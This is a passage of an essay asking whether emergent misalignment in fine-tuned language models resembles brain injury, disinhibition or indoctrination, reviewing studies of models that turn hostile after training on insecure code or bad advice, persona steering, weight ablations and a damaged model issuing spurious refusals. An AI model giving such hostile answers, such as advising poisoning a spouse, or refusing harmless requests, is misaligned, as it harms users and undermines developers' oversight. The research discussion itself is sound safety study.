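Suppose that the player's guilt weight is still 0.6 and his noise is still low, but that 60% of the time he fails to weigh up the options at all and just leaves the money in front of him. He now keeps everything in

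0.6 + 0.4 × 0.12 ≈ 65%

of cases. That is well past one half, although he cares about the other person as much as he ever did. What looks like a preference for money is really a fallback, the thing he does when he makes no decision.

A researcher can detect the fallback by changing what happens if the player does nothing. If the money starts in two equal piles, doing nothing means sharing, and his rate of taking everything drops to 0.4 × 0.12, or about 5%. A player who really has a guilt weight of 0.3 and low noise takes everything 98% of the time in either arrangement.

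In Lockwood's experiment, resting was the obvious fallback for patients who failed to decide, but indecision would have made them rest more when the credits were their own too. Case histories rarely include such a check. When a man with a frontal injury shouts at his wife, it is hard to know whether he wants to frighten her or has lost the restraint that would have stopped him.

A language model might also have a biased fallback, since some of the human writing it learned from is vicious. Its hostile answers would then have a consistent direction even if the model had no new aim. Consistency is therefore weaker evidence of value change than it first appears, and researchers need to test whether the hostility persists when they change the wording, the format and the easiest reply. If it does, there is less reason to call it a mere fallback, just as a player who takes the money wherever the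 researcher puts it can be said to prefer money, at least in the sense of value change used here.

### Is not caring a value?

Lockwood's patients seem to have lost their concern for strangers without gaining anything in its place. An objector could say that losing a concern does not amount to having a new value.

Choices depend on a balance of considerations, so weakening or removing one changes the balance. When the player's guilt weight b falls from 0.6 to 0.3, the weight on his own money, 1 − b, rises from 0.4 to 0.7. That rise is partly an effect of how the formula is written, and a patient need not want money any more than he did before. But he will reliably take it in situations where he used to share. Similarly, a judge who stops caring about mercy has acquired no new principle, but her sentences will change, and lawyers will soon learn to predict them.

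We also usually treat indifference as an attitude, rather than the mere absence of one. Strawson (1963), in *Freedom and Resentment*, describes how much it matters to us whether other people's actions show goodwill towards us or "contempt, indifference, or malevolence". If someone treads on his hand by accident while trying to help, it may hurt as much as if they did it "in contemptuous disregard" of his existence, but he will resent only the second. Mason's (2013) encyclopedia entry on such reactions, *Attitudes, Reactive*, similarly describes the quality of a person's will as good, ill or indifferent.

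The objection is stronger in the case of malice. Removing concern can reduce the guilt weight to zero, but malice needs a negative weight, and it is not obvious how an injury that only takes things away could produce one.

It could if the spite was there all along. Imagine that the guilt weight is the difference between two quantities, concern and spite:

b = concern − spite.

A decent man might have a concern of 0.8 and a spite of 0.2, which gives the familiar guilt weight of 0.6. If an injury destroys all his concern and leaves his spite alone, his guilt weight becomes −0.2. When he is ahead, his utility is now 1.2 times his own payoff minus 0.2 times the other person's, so he would give up one unit of his own payoff to make the other person lose more than six. The injury has made him malicious without adding any new motive, which is what Harlow's idea of release describes.

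No experiment on patients has yet measured concern and spite separately, so this shows only that loss can produce malice. Most of the evidence from patients points only to indifference, whereas the insecure-code model's worst answers look like more than indifference. Either some hostile tendency was already present in the network or the training put it there. If the training put it there, loss doesn't fully explain the change.

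### Is "damage" just a word for change we dislike?

Philosophers often cite Phineas Gage, who was said to be "no longer Gage" after his brain injury, to show that a big enough change of character seems to replace one person with another. Tobia (2015), in *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, suspected that the size of the change mattered less than whether people thought it was for the worse.

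He recruited 140 people online and gave each of them one of two stories. In one, an extremely kind railway worker called Phineas has an iron spike driven into his head and becomes extremely cruel. In the other, Phineas is cruel and becomes kind. The injury and the size of the change are the same in both stories. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether the man after the accident was still Phineas (1) or a different person altogether (7).

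The average was 3.26 when he became cruel and 2.61 when he became kind, a small to moderate difference (0.36 standard deviations). Tobia calls this the Phineas Gage effect. He found it again with another 140 people, using a story by the philosopher Derek Parfit. A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals signs a document giving away the land he will inherit, and makes his wife promise never to let him revoke it, even if he later asks. Years later, he asks. Participants were more willing to call the older man a different person in the original story (3.63) than in a version where he starts as an anti-socialist and later favours the peasants (2.85).

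These results could be used to argue that words like "damage" are moral judgements presented as medical ones. If a spike through the head had made a cruel man kind, perhaps nobody would call him brain-damaged, and people might say he had finally become his true self. Psychiatrists have made mistakes of this kind. They classified homosexuality as an illness until the 1970s, and a nineteenth-century American doctor invented a disease, drapetomania, to explain why slaves ran away.

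The experiments do not establish this conclusion. Tobia asked participants whether Phineas was the same person, not whether he was damaged. All four average ratings were also below the midpoint of 4, so participants leaned towards thinking he was the same person even when he became cruel. Tobia suggests that "no longer Gage" may be an exaggeration, like "I am not myself today". Others doubt that morality causes such judgements. Taylor, Kalbach and Rose report from three studies that the judgements depended directly on whether the person had lost his purpose in life.

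Better evidence comes from patients whom an injury seems to have improved. In *Neural correlates of improvements in personality and behavior following a neurological event*, King and Manzel (2020) studied 97 people who had had events such as a stroke or the removal of a benign tumour. A relative or friend rated each of them on social behaviour, irritability, blunted emotion, distress and planning. Some had improved in at least one of these respects, and their damage was most often at the very front of both frontal lobes or towards the front of the upper outer part of the right one.

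These patients had been more disturbed than the others before the lesion, and King and Manzel suggest that it toned down their previously extreme emotions. Part of the improvement may be a statistical illusion. People who start with the worst ratings have the most room to improve, and rating errors alone would make some of them appear to improve. The link with particular areas of the brain is harder to explain this way, though the researchers call their evidence preliminary.

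Even so, nobody doubts that these people had brain damage. A surgeon can see damage to a patient's frontal lobe without knowing whether his family thinks he is nicer now. Parfit's nobleman shows that people can also deplore a change that doesn't come from damage. His wife may think that he has betrayed everything he stood for, but she has no reason to suspect a brain injury. So whether people welcome a change doesn't show whether damage caused it.

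Our dislikes do affect where we look for damage. A family is more likely to consult a neurologist when a relative becomes cruel than when he becomes kind, and AI developers examine a model more closely when it praises the Nazis. We can correct for this by deciding in advance what would count as a loss. If fine-tuning made a rude model polite but ruined its arithmetic, the model would be degraded, even if its users preferred it.

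Parfit's story also helps answer the suggestion that real values need the right kind of history, which an injury can't supply. The young nobleman says his ideals are essential to him, and he asks his wife to regard the older man as his "corrupted later self". He might well deny that the older man's opinions deserve any respect. But the older man wants to keep his land, acts accordingly, and would be easy to predict, so he now values keeping it, however he came to want it.

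If we kept the word "values" for attitudes acquired in a respectable way, we would need another word for the stable priorities of people who were indoctrinated as children or became callous in a war, because those priorities explain their behaviour just as values do. How a husband acquired his priorities may matter a great deal for other questions, such as whether his wife should honour his earlier wishes or his present ones, but it doesn't change what he will choose.

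### Does an injury excuse?

When we learn that a violent man has a brain injury, we usually blame him less. Since we would have blamed him for malice, we are inclined to conclude that he acted without real malice. This may be the main reason people feel that damage and bad values exclude each other.

Strawson distinguishes excuses about the act from excuses about the person. "He didn't mean to", "he hadn't realized" and "he was pushed" are about the act, and imply that there was nothing wrong with the person's attitude, despite the harm. "He's only a child" and "he's a hopeless schizophrenic" are about the person, and imply that resenting him is out of place, whatever he meant.

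We tend to adopt what Strawson calls the *objective attitude* toward such people. We think about how to manage, treat, cure or avoid them. We may fear or pity them, but we don't resent them, forgive them or feel grateful to them.

A brain injury can support either sort of excuse. A man with aphasia who insults his nurse because the wrong word came out did not mean to, and he felt no ill will. The other excuse applies to Franz Binz, the furrier who began to enjoy tormenting other patients after his fall. His injury may be an excellent reason not to blame him, but it gives us no reason to doubt that he enjoyed it. The exclusion claim assumes that every injury is like the first man's.

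Someone with a stricter view of malice might object that it requires understanding why other people matter, and that Binz could have lost this understanding. If he did, he was not malicious in the fullest sense. But he would still have looked for people to frighten and made choices that favoured their distress. That is enough to count as value change, which does not imply guilt.

Strawson adds that a person who takes a wholly objective attitude to someone can still fight him, or even negotiate with him, but can't reason or quarrel with him. Negotiating with someone is hardly possible without some idea of what he wants. Hospital staff who no longer blame a patient still have to know whether he lashes out when startled or waits until the corridor is empty, because the first patient needs a quiet room and the second needs watching. Similarly, developers can retrain, restrict or withdraw a hostile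 model without deciding whether it deserves blame, but which they should do depends on what its answers tend to favour.

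## Is harmful fine-tuning a kind of injury?

Fine-tuning differs from Phineas Gage's brain injury because every training example shows the model what to write, whereas the iron rod that injured Gage conveyed no information. When a model turns hostile after fine-tuning on insecure code, the training may have broken something that was holding the hostility back, or the model may have learned to be hostile from the examples.

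Fine-tuning is much more like a brain injury if the hostility was there already and got out. The two explanations lead to different predictions.

| | If loss releases the hostility | If the model learns the hostility |
|---|---|---|
| Does the content of the examples matter? | Not much, provided the training does enough damage | A great deal |
| What does the hostile model resemble? | The base model, as it was before anyone trained it to behave | A character who would write such examples |
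| Can a model without safety training turn hostile? | No, it has no restraint to lose | Yes |
| Can a model turn hostile when nothing has been taken away? | No | Yes |

### Hughlings Jackson and release

The idea that damage can bring out behaviour has a long history in neurology. The London neurologist John Hughlings Jackson pictured the nervous system as a series of levels, in which the higher, later-evolved levels direct and restrain the lower ones. When a higher level is damaged, the patient loses some abilities, which Jackson called *negative* symptoms. The lower levels are also no longer restrained by it, and he called what they then do *positive* symptoms. In lectures in 1884, he compared such a patient to a country that suddenly loses its government. The country goes without the government's services and also suffers disorder from the people the government used to control.

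After a stroke, for example, a patient's leg may be weak but kick too hard when a doctor taps the knee. The weakness is a negative symptom, while the kick is a positive one because it comes from a healthy spinal cord that the brain no longer restrains. Jackson also described patients who could hardly speak but could still swear.

On this theory the injury only takes things away, and healthy tissue produces everything the patient now does. The behaviour an injury releases is therefore never new. For example, a patient who kicks after a stroke already knew how to kick. The theory doesn't fit every patient. KM became gentler after a surgeon removed more of his frontal lobes, so his violence had probably come partly from activity in the damaged tissue.

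A chat model has no separate upper level for fine-tuning to destroy. It learns to predict threats and abuse before developers train it to behave, which makes it seem a good candidate for release, but the later training adjusts the same weights as the earlier training. Any restraint therefore has to be a pattern within the same network that can produce the abuse.

### The case for loss

*Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned*, a 2025 post on the AI Alignment Forum, applies this idea to GPT-4o. It compares the training that OpenAI added after pretraining to a "superego", Freud's term for the part of the mind that keeps desires in check. It suggests that fine-tuning on insecure code breaks the superego, and that the model goes back to predicting text much as it did after pretraining.

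They repeated the original fine-tuning and found that many of the replies were odd but not hostile. When they asked the model what it would do as ruler of the world, it proposed to make kindness mandatory and set up "empathy centers". When they told it to behave as if drunk, it rambled through the story of Oedipus. In one prompt, "a very muslim woman" asked what it thought of God, and the reply included the words "As a Muslim, I", as if the model were continuing her text instead of answering her. Sometimes it produced no text.

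The researchers reasoned that a model without a superego should write more like a person. They collected 100 replies from the fine-tuned model and 100 from ordinary GPT-4o, to prompts about God and drunkenness, and had GPT-4o estimate how likely a human was to have written each one. The fine-tuned model's replies scored far higher. They also pointed out that the original experiment had found a drop in coherence, which damage should cause.

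They admit that some results don't fit. The model fine-tuned on secure code also became less coherent but did not turn hostile, so the superego can't be a single thing that always breaks in the same way. They can't explain why hostility was more common when the model had to answer in a code-like format. They also can't explain the results from the "evil numbers" training set, in which the model only had to continue lists of numbers that included figures such as 666.

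One of the researchers behind the original experiment replied that the post was frustrating. The original paper had already reported that all the fine-tuned models lost coherence and that the hostile one behaved inconsistently. The important comparison was with the control models, but the post had compared the insecure-code model only with ordinary GPT-4o. If the secure-code model also sounds more human, the chatty tone is a side effect of training on code, unrelated to the hostility. The post's authors agreed that this was worth testing.

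Another problem with their theory is that the insecure-code model still refused most dangerous requests, and refusing those is the most obvious job of a superego. It also isn't clear that an uninhibited writer would be malicious, since most people offered a wish don't ask for the power to kill.

Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, compared a hostile model with its base model more directly. He used three versions of a Qwen model with 32 billion weights: the base model, the chat model, and the chat model after fine-tuning on insecure code. He calculated the probability each version gave to the reply "I wish I could kill humans who are dangerous to me". The chat model's probability fell as the sentence became more threatening. The base model and the insecure-code model gave it much higher probabilities, which were very similar to each other.

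Giordani also looked inside the networks at their *activations*, the numbers that each layer passes to the next while the model processes a text. For each layer he calculated

v = average activation of the chat model − average activation of the base model,

which gives the direction in which the chat training had moved the network. He then measured how far each model lay along v. In the early layers the insecure-code model was close to the chat model, but in the deeper layers it drifted back towards the base model. He concludes that the fine-tuning eroded the earlier safety training and added nothing new.

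He made these measurements while the models were processing insecure code. A model that has just learned to write such code will probably process it differently from a model that avoids it, whether or not it is hostile on other topics. The comparison included neither of the control models, so it can't show whether the differences reflect hostility or only the learned coding habit.

If fine-tuning returns a model to its earlier state, the hostile model should also do badly on the same questions as the base model. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared the two models' harmlessness scores question by question, on sets of 320 and 1,414 questions. The average correlation was only about 0.3, so the base model's scores account for about 9% of the variation in the hostile model's. Scoring errors would hide some of the resemblance, but the resemblance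 would have to be much stronger to count as a return to the base model.

Schreiber and Goldstein, who found consistent emergent misalignment in only two of 12 open models, have better evidence for loss. They tested the models at intervals during training and found that hostility appeared late. By step 8 of 40, one run of DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure-coding task but was no more misaligned than a model trained on secure code. Across the seven runs that became misaligned, the last safe checkpoint had reached an average of 93% of the final skill (range 75% to 100%). A model can evidently learn to write insecure code without becoming hostile, so the hostility looks like damage from training for too long.

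The researchers couldn't stop GPT-4o's fine-tuning partway through because OpenAI doesn't give customers access to the intermediate versions, so they made each weight update much smaller by using 3% of the default learning rate. The model kept 97.7% of its skill at the task and showed 76.5% less misalignment.

Models that were better aligned at the start also lost more alignment (r = −0.60), even after Schreiber and Goldstein allowed for model size. They see this as a sign that fine-tuning erodes something the models already had. But a model that starts near the bottom of the scale has little room to fall, and they acknowledge that better-aligned models may be more sensitive to any fine-tuning.

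Two further results suggest that harmless training can do some of the same damage. Zhang and colleagues trained models on people's online answers to chemistry questions. Even the most upvoted answers caused some misalignment, though less than the most downvoted ones. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) found that the teaching version of the insecure code gave no protection in a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. The model gave no hostile answers before training, but it gave them in 4.5–8.0% of cases after training on the teaching version and in 1.8–5.2% after training on the ordinary insecure code.

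### Why the content matters

Schreiber and Goldstein's own method makes it hard to blame overtraining alone. They define emergent misalignment as a difference:

effect = misalignment after insecure code − misalignment after secure code.

Both models trained for the same number of steps, so any harm from training on code for too long should affect both and largely cancel out when we compare them. The remaining difference must come from what the code contained. Models turned hostile after overtraining on bad examples, an effect that overtraining on good examples did not have.

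Their medical experiment also counts against the simple idea that training gradually wears down a general restraint. When they trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned, on average after learning only about 39% of the task. Stopping early never prevented this without losing more than a tenth of the skill. Part of the reason is that the test questions are about harm and safety, which are close to the subject of the training. But that explanation depends on the content of the training, and gradual wear gives no obvious reason for the restraint to fail sooner when the examples are about medicine.

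Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, kept each training set at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. With health advice, misalignment appeared when a quarter of the answers were wrong, while with code it took three quarters. If training on any 6,000 examples were enough to break a restraint, the share of bad ones should hardly have mattered.

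They also fine-tuned a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. It became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. The loss account could still be right, because even this model had been trained to be helpful and may have lost that. Base models are a cleaner test because they have had no such training. Two of Schreiber and Goldstein's base models became significantly more misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code than on secure code, though each did so in only one of two runs.

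In another experiment, Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning on o3-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. The model wrote its own answers instead of being shown bad ones, and a grader rewarded the inaccurate ones. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written answer, yet the model still became broadly misaligned. This time the helpful-only version became more misaligned than the version with safety training. Safety training therefore does seem to hold something back, as the loss account says. But if losing it were the whole cause, the helpful-only version should have been harder to corrupt, because it had no safety training to lose.

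### A villain inside the network

Wang and colleagues then looked for what had changed inside GPT-4o. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many simpler patterns called features. Only a few features are active at any moment. Theirs had 2.1 million features, and they trained it on text from GPT-4o's pretraining because they expected the important patterns to have formed then.

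They ranked the features by how much more active they became after fine-tuning on bad answers, and tested the top 1,000 by *steering*. This means adding a feature's direction to the model's activations while it writes:

h′ = h + αd.

Here h is the model's activation, d is the feature's direction, and α sets the strength of the push. A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative one weakens it. If strengthening a feature causes hostility and weakening it reduces hostility, the feature contributes to the hostility and isn't just a side effect of it.

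Ten features passed both tests. Wang and colleagues call the most powerful one the "toxic persona". In ordinary text it is most active in quotations from morally dubious characters. The examples in OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) include two German airmen joking about an attack on a crowd at Ashford and a schemer in a piece of Harry Potter fan fiction. Several of the other features involved sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

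Strengthening the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers in the style of a comic-book villain. Weakening it almost eliminated the misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but worked less well in one trained on bad legal advice. The feature's activity also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the main set of experiments.

This is the best evidence against the claim that hostility requires a loss, because the researchers made the untouched model hostile by adding something, without removing anything. It is not conclusive, since strong enough steering might overpower a restraint that is still intact. OpenAI also calls steering a "blunt instrument" that sometimes makes the answers incoherent.

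Nadaf ran a similar test on the smaller Qwen model but identified the pattern before any harmful training. He had the model process the same reply twice, once after a description of the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a description of the speaker as careful. Since the reply was identical, the difference in activations came from the description. He found much the same difference in four unrelated subjects, including code.

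When he removed this pattern from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning, hostile answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing an equally large random pattern made no difference. When he added the pattern to the model that had never been fine-tuned, hostile answers rose with the amount added, up to 45.4%. The removal result is weaker than it looks, because the model also failed to learn the narrow task, so removing the pattern may have stopped the training from working at all. The addition result does not have this problem because it involved no fine-tuning.

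Both experiments suggest that the model could already write as a villain before anyone fine-tuned it on bad examples. This agrees with Jackson's principle that released behaviour is never new. The experiments also suggest that a push towards the villain is enough to bring this behaviour out, and the bad examples seem to provide that push.

### Why learn so much from so little?

It is still strange that a model learns general hostility from insecure code, because the simplest thing to learn would be to write insecure code and otherwise behave as before.

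Wang and colleagues attribute the hostility to how training works. Each update makes the training examples more probable, and strengthening the toxic persona does this because such a character is more likely to give people bad code. The same character also has opinions about women, money and murder, so the model picks those up too.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues asked why the broad lesson wins in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026). Suppose that every example in a training set is bad medical advice. A model could learn either of two rules:

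- *narrow:* give bad advice if the question is about medicine
- *broad:* give bad advice.

Both rules predict the training examples equally well. The narrow rule needs an extra condition, but learning it never improves a prediction because every question in the set is about medicine. Soligo and colleagues found that a model can learn the narrow rule if researchers penalise it for changing its answers on other subjects. Zhang and colleagues report that Soligo's team also showed the broad solution is much easier to reach, judging by its efficiency and stability. A solution is efficient if a small change in the weights makes the examples much more probable, and stable if it still works after small disturbances to the weights.

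Zhang and colleagues tried another way to find a narrow solution. They trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice and varied how the size of the updates rose and fell during training. No schedule produced a model that learned the examples as well as the others did but behaved clearly better elsewhere. In most of their experiments, the better a model predicted its training examples, the more misaligned it was. This slightly weakens the argument from late onset, because a model's predictions can keep improving after its coding skill levels off. Schreiber and Goldstein's models may therefore still have been learning something when they turned hostile.

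Other researchers doubt that a persona is the right explanation. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, collected 822 questions that people had put to chatbots and that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before any harmful training, they measured how far each question was from the training examples in the model's activations:

distance = 1 − cos(question, average training example).

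The cosine is 1 when two patterns of activation point in the same direction, so similar texts have a distance near zero. After fine-tuning, the closer a question was to the examples, the more evil the answer tended to be. The average correlation was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training set, compared with −0.07 before the fine-tuning. (Averaging the questions in groups of up to 20, as Li and colleagues did, makes such a correlation look stronger than it would be for single questions.)

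Models that were simply told to act evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind. Li and colleagues conclude that the hostility spreads from the training examples, and that fine-tuning does not switch on a general evil character. When they rewrote advice as code, and code as advice, while keeping the content the same, the rate of misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) similarly found the effect very sensitive to minor features of the training data, such as the length of the replies.

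Li's results count against the single-villain theory, but they count more strongly against the theory that fine-tuning breaks a general restraint. If it did, hostility should appear wherever a hostile answer is possible, not mainly near the training examples. A defender of the lost-restraint theory could reply that the restraint breaks only locally, where training has the strongest effect. But they would then have to explain why training on secure code, which affects almost the same area, does so little harm.

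Nadaf's measurements of the first weight update give the loss account some support. He calculated how closely that update pointed in the direction that makes hostile answers more probable than harmless ones, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Insecure code scored 0.019, ordinary friendly chat scored 0.023, and a random change to the weights scored almost exactly zero. Almost any training on real text seems to nudge a chat model toward hostile answers. Giving the same insecure code a harmful rather than an educational framing increased the nudge by only about 7%.

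The first training step predicted fairly well which questions would shift most towards hostile answers as training went on (r = 0.77–0.80). However, the size of the push towards hostility does not reliably predict how hostile a model becomes. Nadaf examined three models that had become broadly misaligned, and their complete weight changes pointed in the hostile direction much less than a first step on friendly chat did.

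Giordani's results on framing also favour learning, because even the erosion he describes depends on what the examples mean. He compared the learning signals from the insecure code with those from the teaching version, which has identical replies, and found that they were often unrelated or even opposed. He takes this to mean that the model was adapting to the intention behind the request as well as to the code. However, he centred the signals on their average before comparing them, which can make two groups look more opposed than they are.

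### What unspecific damage looks like

The obvious way to test the loss account is to damage a model without teaching it anything. Several groups did this in 2026 to study language.

*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, the study that examined damaged models with a test for aphasia, used five models with about a billion weights each. Its authors set randomly chosen weights to zero:

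W′ = W ⊙ M.

Each entry of M is either 1, which leaves the matching weight in W unchanged, or 0, which sets it to zero. This kind of lesion can only remove weights, whereas low-rank adaptation adds another matrix to W.

The damaged models repeated themselves in 43% of their outputs and went off topic in 39%. One kept writing that a boy was pushing a girl. Another broke off its description of a park scene to apologise that it could not fulfil the request. This single example suggests that damage can release refusals as well as insults.

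*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes more selective damage. The researchers searched for small sets of attention heads, the parts of a model that relate one word to others, whose removal would make the output resemble a particular kind of aphasia. They succeeded in 38 of 42 attempts, according to a program they had trained to classify the text. In these cases, the model told the story of Cinderella in broken fragments, or fluently but without making sense. In the other four, it produced what they call a "model scramble", mechanical garble that no patient produces.

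Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, added random noise to a model that can name pictures, one layer at a time. They compared its mistakes with those of 278 people with aphasia. For 97.8% of these people, some pattern of noise matched at least six of the seven response categories. The categories include related words, such as "moth" for a butterfly, and invented ones, such as "flitterfly".

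None of the three scoring schemes has a category for hostility. The first counts symptoms of disordered language, the second sorts text into types of aphasia, and the third classifies one-word answers. A threat in fluent English could have passed as normal speech. These studies show that crude damage usually disorders language, but they can't rule out that it also makes some models hostile. The models in the first study were also very small, and models that small rarely turn hostile even after training on insecure code.

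As a control for his injection experiment, Nadaf added random patterns of the same strength to the model's activations, and hostile answers did not increase. This is evidence that disturbing a chat model is not enough to make it hostile, although a temporary disturbance to the activations is different from a permanent loss of weights. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* that deleting certain weights before fine-tuning makes emergent misalignment *less* likely, so the hostility seems to require some parts of the model to be intact.

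A better test would be to erase random weights in a large chat model until it had lost as much coherence as the insecure-code model, then ask it the same questions about wishes and husbands. If its answers were confused but still polite, that would be strong evidence against the loss account.

### Lesion, disinhibition or indoctrination?

Of the three, a lesion is the worst match for harmful fine-tuning. A lesion destroys everything in the area it affects, and a language model damaged this way tends to produce repetitive or rambling text. The insecure-code model, however, mostly writes good sentences, and its behaviour depends on the content of its training examples.

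Disinhibition is a better comparison. Alcohol weakens a person's restraint without teaching him anything, and he may then say things he has thought for years. The fine-tuned model also seems to draw on something it had before. But alcohol has the same effect however the bottle is labeled, whereas the effect of training GPT-4o on flawed code depended greatly on whether the user had asked for the flaws, even though the code was the same.

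Harmful fine-tuning most closely resembles indoctrination. In both, someone repeatedly presents a chosen set of examples without any alternative, and this changes how the learner behaves in situations well beyond those examples. The effect on a model depends on the share of bad examples and the apparent intention behind them, as we would expect if the model is learning from what the examples mean.

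The comparison with indoctrination is loose in two ways. First, indoctrination usually involves a doctrine, and nobody told GPT-4o that humans deserve to suffer. The model is more like a trainee whose firm has him cheat customers all day, and who begins to treat his friends the same way. Second, the model changes much faster than a person would, since people rarely become cruel after a few thousand examples of bad workmanship. This is probably because the model could already write in a cruel character's voice and the training only had to make that voice more likely, so the comparison with disinhibition is partly right.

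"Erosion" and "learning" can also be two names for the same change. If an answer is either harmful or harmless, then

P(harmful) + P(harmless) = 1,

and training that raises the first probability must lower the second. One researcher can say that the model learned to be hostile and another that it lost its alignment, without disagreeing about anything. For the loss to count as degradation, the model must have lost an *ability*, something it could have used for good or bad ends.

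Coherence is the best candidate for something that fine-tuning damaged, since the fine-tuned GPT-4o models lost some of it. But the secure-code model also lost coherence and stayed friendly, so that loss probably didn't make the insecure-code model hostile. Acquired sociopathy is different, because Lockwood's patients were less willing to work for a stranger as a result of their injuries. The insecure-code model may be somewhat damaged but hostile mainly because of what it learned. If so, it is not a counterexample to the exclusion claim, which is about hostility caused by damage.

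## Do hostile models resemble the patients?

Harmful fine-tuning may work more like indoctrination than like a head wound, but different causes can produce similar conditions. Neurologists recognise acquired sociopathy by its profile of lost and preserved abilities. The patient EVR kept his intelligence and his knowledge of social rules but lost his work, savings and marriages. Researchers have now measured enough about hostile models to compare their profile with the patients'.

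### General ability

In patients, bad conduct and poor test scores are largely separate problems, as the larger Iowa study found.

Domingues and colleagues built the EMERGE benchmark partly to separate the two in models. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 data sets known to cause emergent misalignment. They tested the resulting models for eight kinds of bad behaviour: abuse, hostility to humans, dangerous advice, help with weapons of mass destruction, deception, discrimination, made-up facts and flattery. They left out test questions on the same subject as the training data, so a model trained on bad medical advice could not count as broadly misaligned just for giving more of it. For 12 of the 13 data sets they also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers, and the controls hardly changed.

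For each behaviour they calculated

shift = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before).

If a model misbehaved 20% of the time before fine-tuning and 60% afterwards, its shift is 0.5, because the rate rose by 40 of a possible 80 percentage points. The table gives each model's average over all behaviours and data sets. The last two columns are changes in percentage points.

| Model | Average shift | Capability | Coherent answers |
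|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

The contrast between Ministral and Gemma-3-4B has already shown that lost capability can't be the whole explanation. It isn't a necessary condition either, since the behavior of Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-32B worsened considerably, about as much as Gemma-3-4B's, with no drop in their test scores.

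Coherence is a less clear case. It fell in nearly every model that shifted, but Qwen3-8B, which lost the most coherence, shifted only moderately. Domingues and colleagues regard the loss as a side effect of fine-tuning.

Their figures have two weaknesses. They trained each combination of model and data set only once, and other researchers have found that repeated runs can differ a great deal. They also scored four of the eight behaviours, including deception and made-up facts, against a reference answer, so a model that has forgotten something can look as if it is misbehaving. This scoring problem can't explain the rise in abuse and hostility to humans, which they scored without a reference.

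Results from other models agree. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* reports no detectable loss on the MMLU knowledge test in four large models after training on insecure code. For one of them, a Qwen model with 235 billion weights, the version trained on *secure* code scored slightly lower on coherence than the version trained on insecure code (46 against 51 out of 100) but much higher on alignment (82 against 61). Edward Turner and colleagues have made hostile models whose answers are coherent 99% of the time.

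Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, reduced the hostility without reducing coherence. They trained three copies of a small Qwen model, one each on bad medical, financial and sports advice. In each copy, they replaced the output of five attention heads with the output of the same heads in the original model. On nine test questions, the financial copy's rate of misaligned answers fell from 50.7% to 12.5%, while its coherent answers rose from 118 to 132 out of 144. Replacing the output of other heads, chosen at random, left the rate at 55.3%. Nine questions is a small test, but the result would be surprising if hostility were one symptom of a general breakdown.

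Hostile models are like EVR in this respect, but the similarity is weak evidence because a healthy person of bad character would also have normal test scores.

### Moral knowledge

Most patients injured as adults can still explain the rules they break. Orgad and colleagues found a similar separation between knowledge and behaviour in chat models, using a method they compare with lesion studies of the brain. They looked for weights that help a model write harmful answers but matter little for ordinary tasks, and set them to zero. Zeroing at most one weight in 100,000 greatly reduced harmful answers, even when the researchers used tricks that normally get round refusals. The models could still recognise a harmful request and explain what was wrong with it. They did somewhat worse at following instructions, and refused some harmless questions about money.

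In another experiment, Orgad and colleagues removed a different small set of weights before fine-tuning models on bad advice. The models still learned to give the bad advice but became less misaligned on other subjects. Removing random weights or the set from the first experiment did not have the same effect. The result is cleaner than Nadaf's, whose intervention also stopped the model from learning its narrow task. Obeying a harmful request and turning hostile unprompted therefore seem to depend on partly different weights. That would help explain how the insecure-code model could refuse to give a recipe for napalm but still suggest poisoning a husband with antifreeze.

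These lesions made models less harmful, the opposite of what happened to Gage. The models most resemble KM, a patient who became gentler after his operation. A lesion's effect on behavior depends on what the lost tissue or weights had been doing.

Orgad and colleagues tested knowledge of harm in models that had not been made hostile. The evidence from hostile models is more mixed. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on six harmful data sets, and asked each of the six versions to rate the harmfulness of other models' answers from 1 to 5. All six rated harmless answers as more harmful than they were, and harmful answers as less harmful. The version trained on risky financial advice typically rated completely harmless answers about two points too high. The models might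 give such ratings because they have taken on the character of a villain who sees harm as normal. But uncertainty would also move ratings towards the middle of the scale, and Weckauff and colleagues say their data can't separate the two explanations.

Another of their tests suggests that the models can still tell harmful answers from harmless ones. They showed each version its own earlier answer next to an invented answer of the opposite kind, and asked which it would be more likely to produce. The insecure-code version chose its own answer 97% of the time when that answer was harmless, but only 14% of the time when it was very harmful. In both cases it usually chose the harmless answer, which it could hardly have done so reliably if it had no way to tell the two apart.

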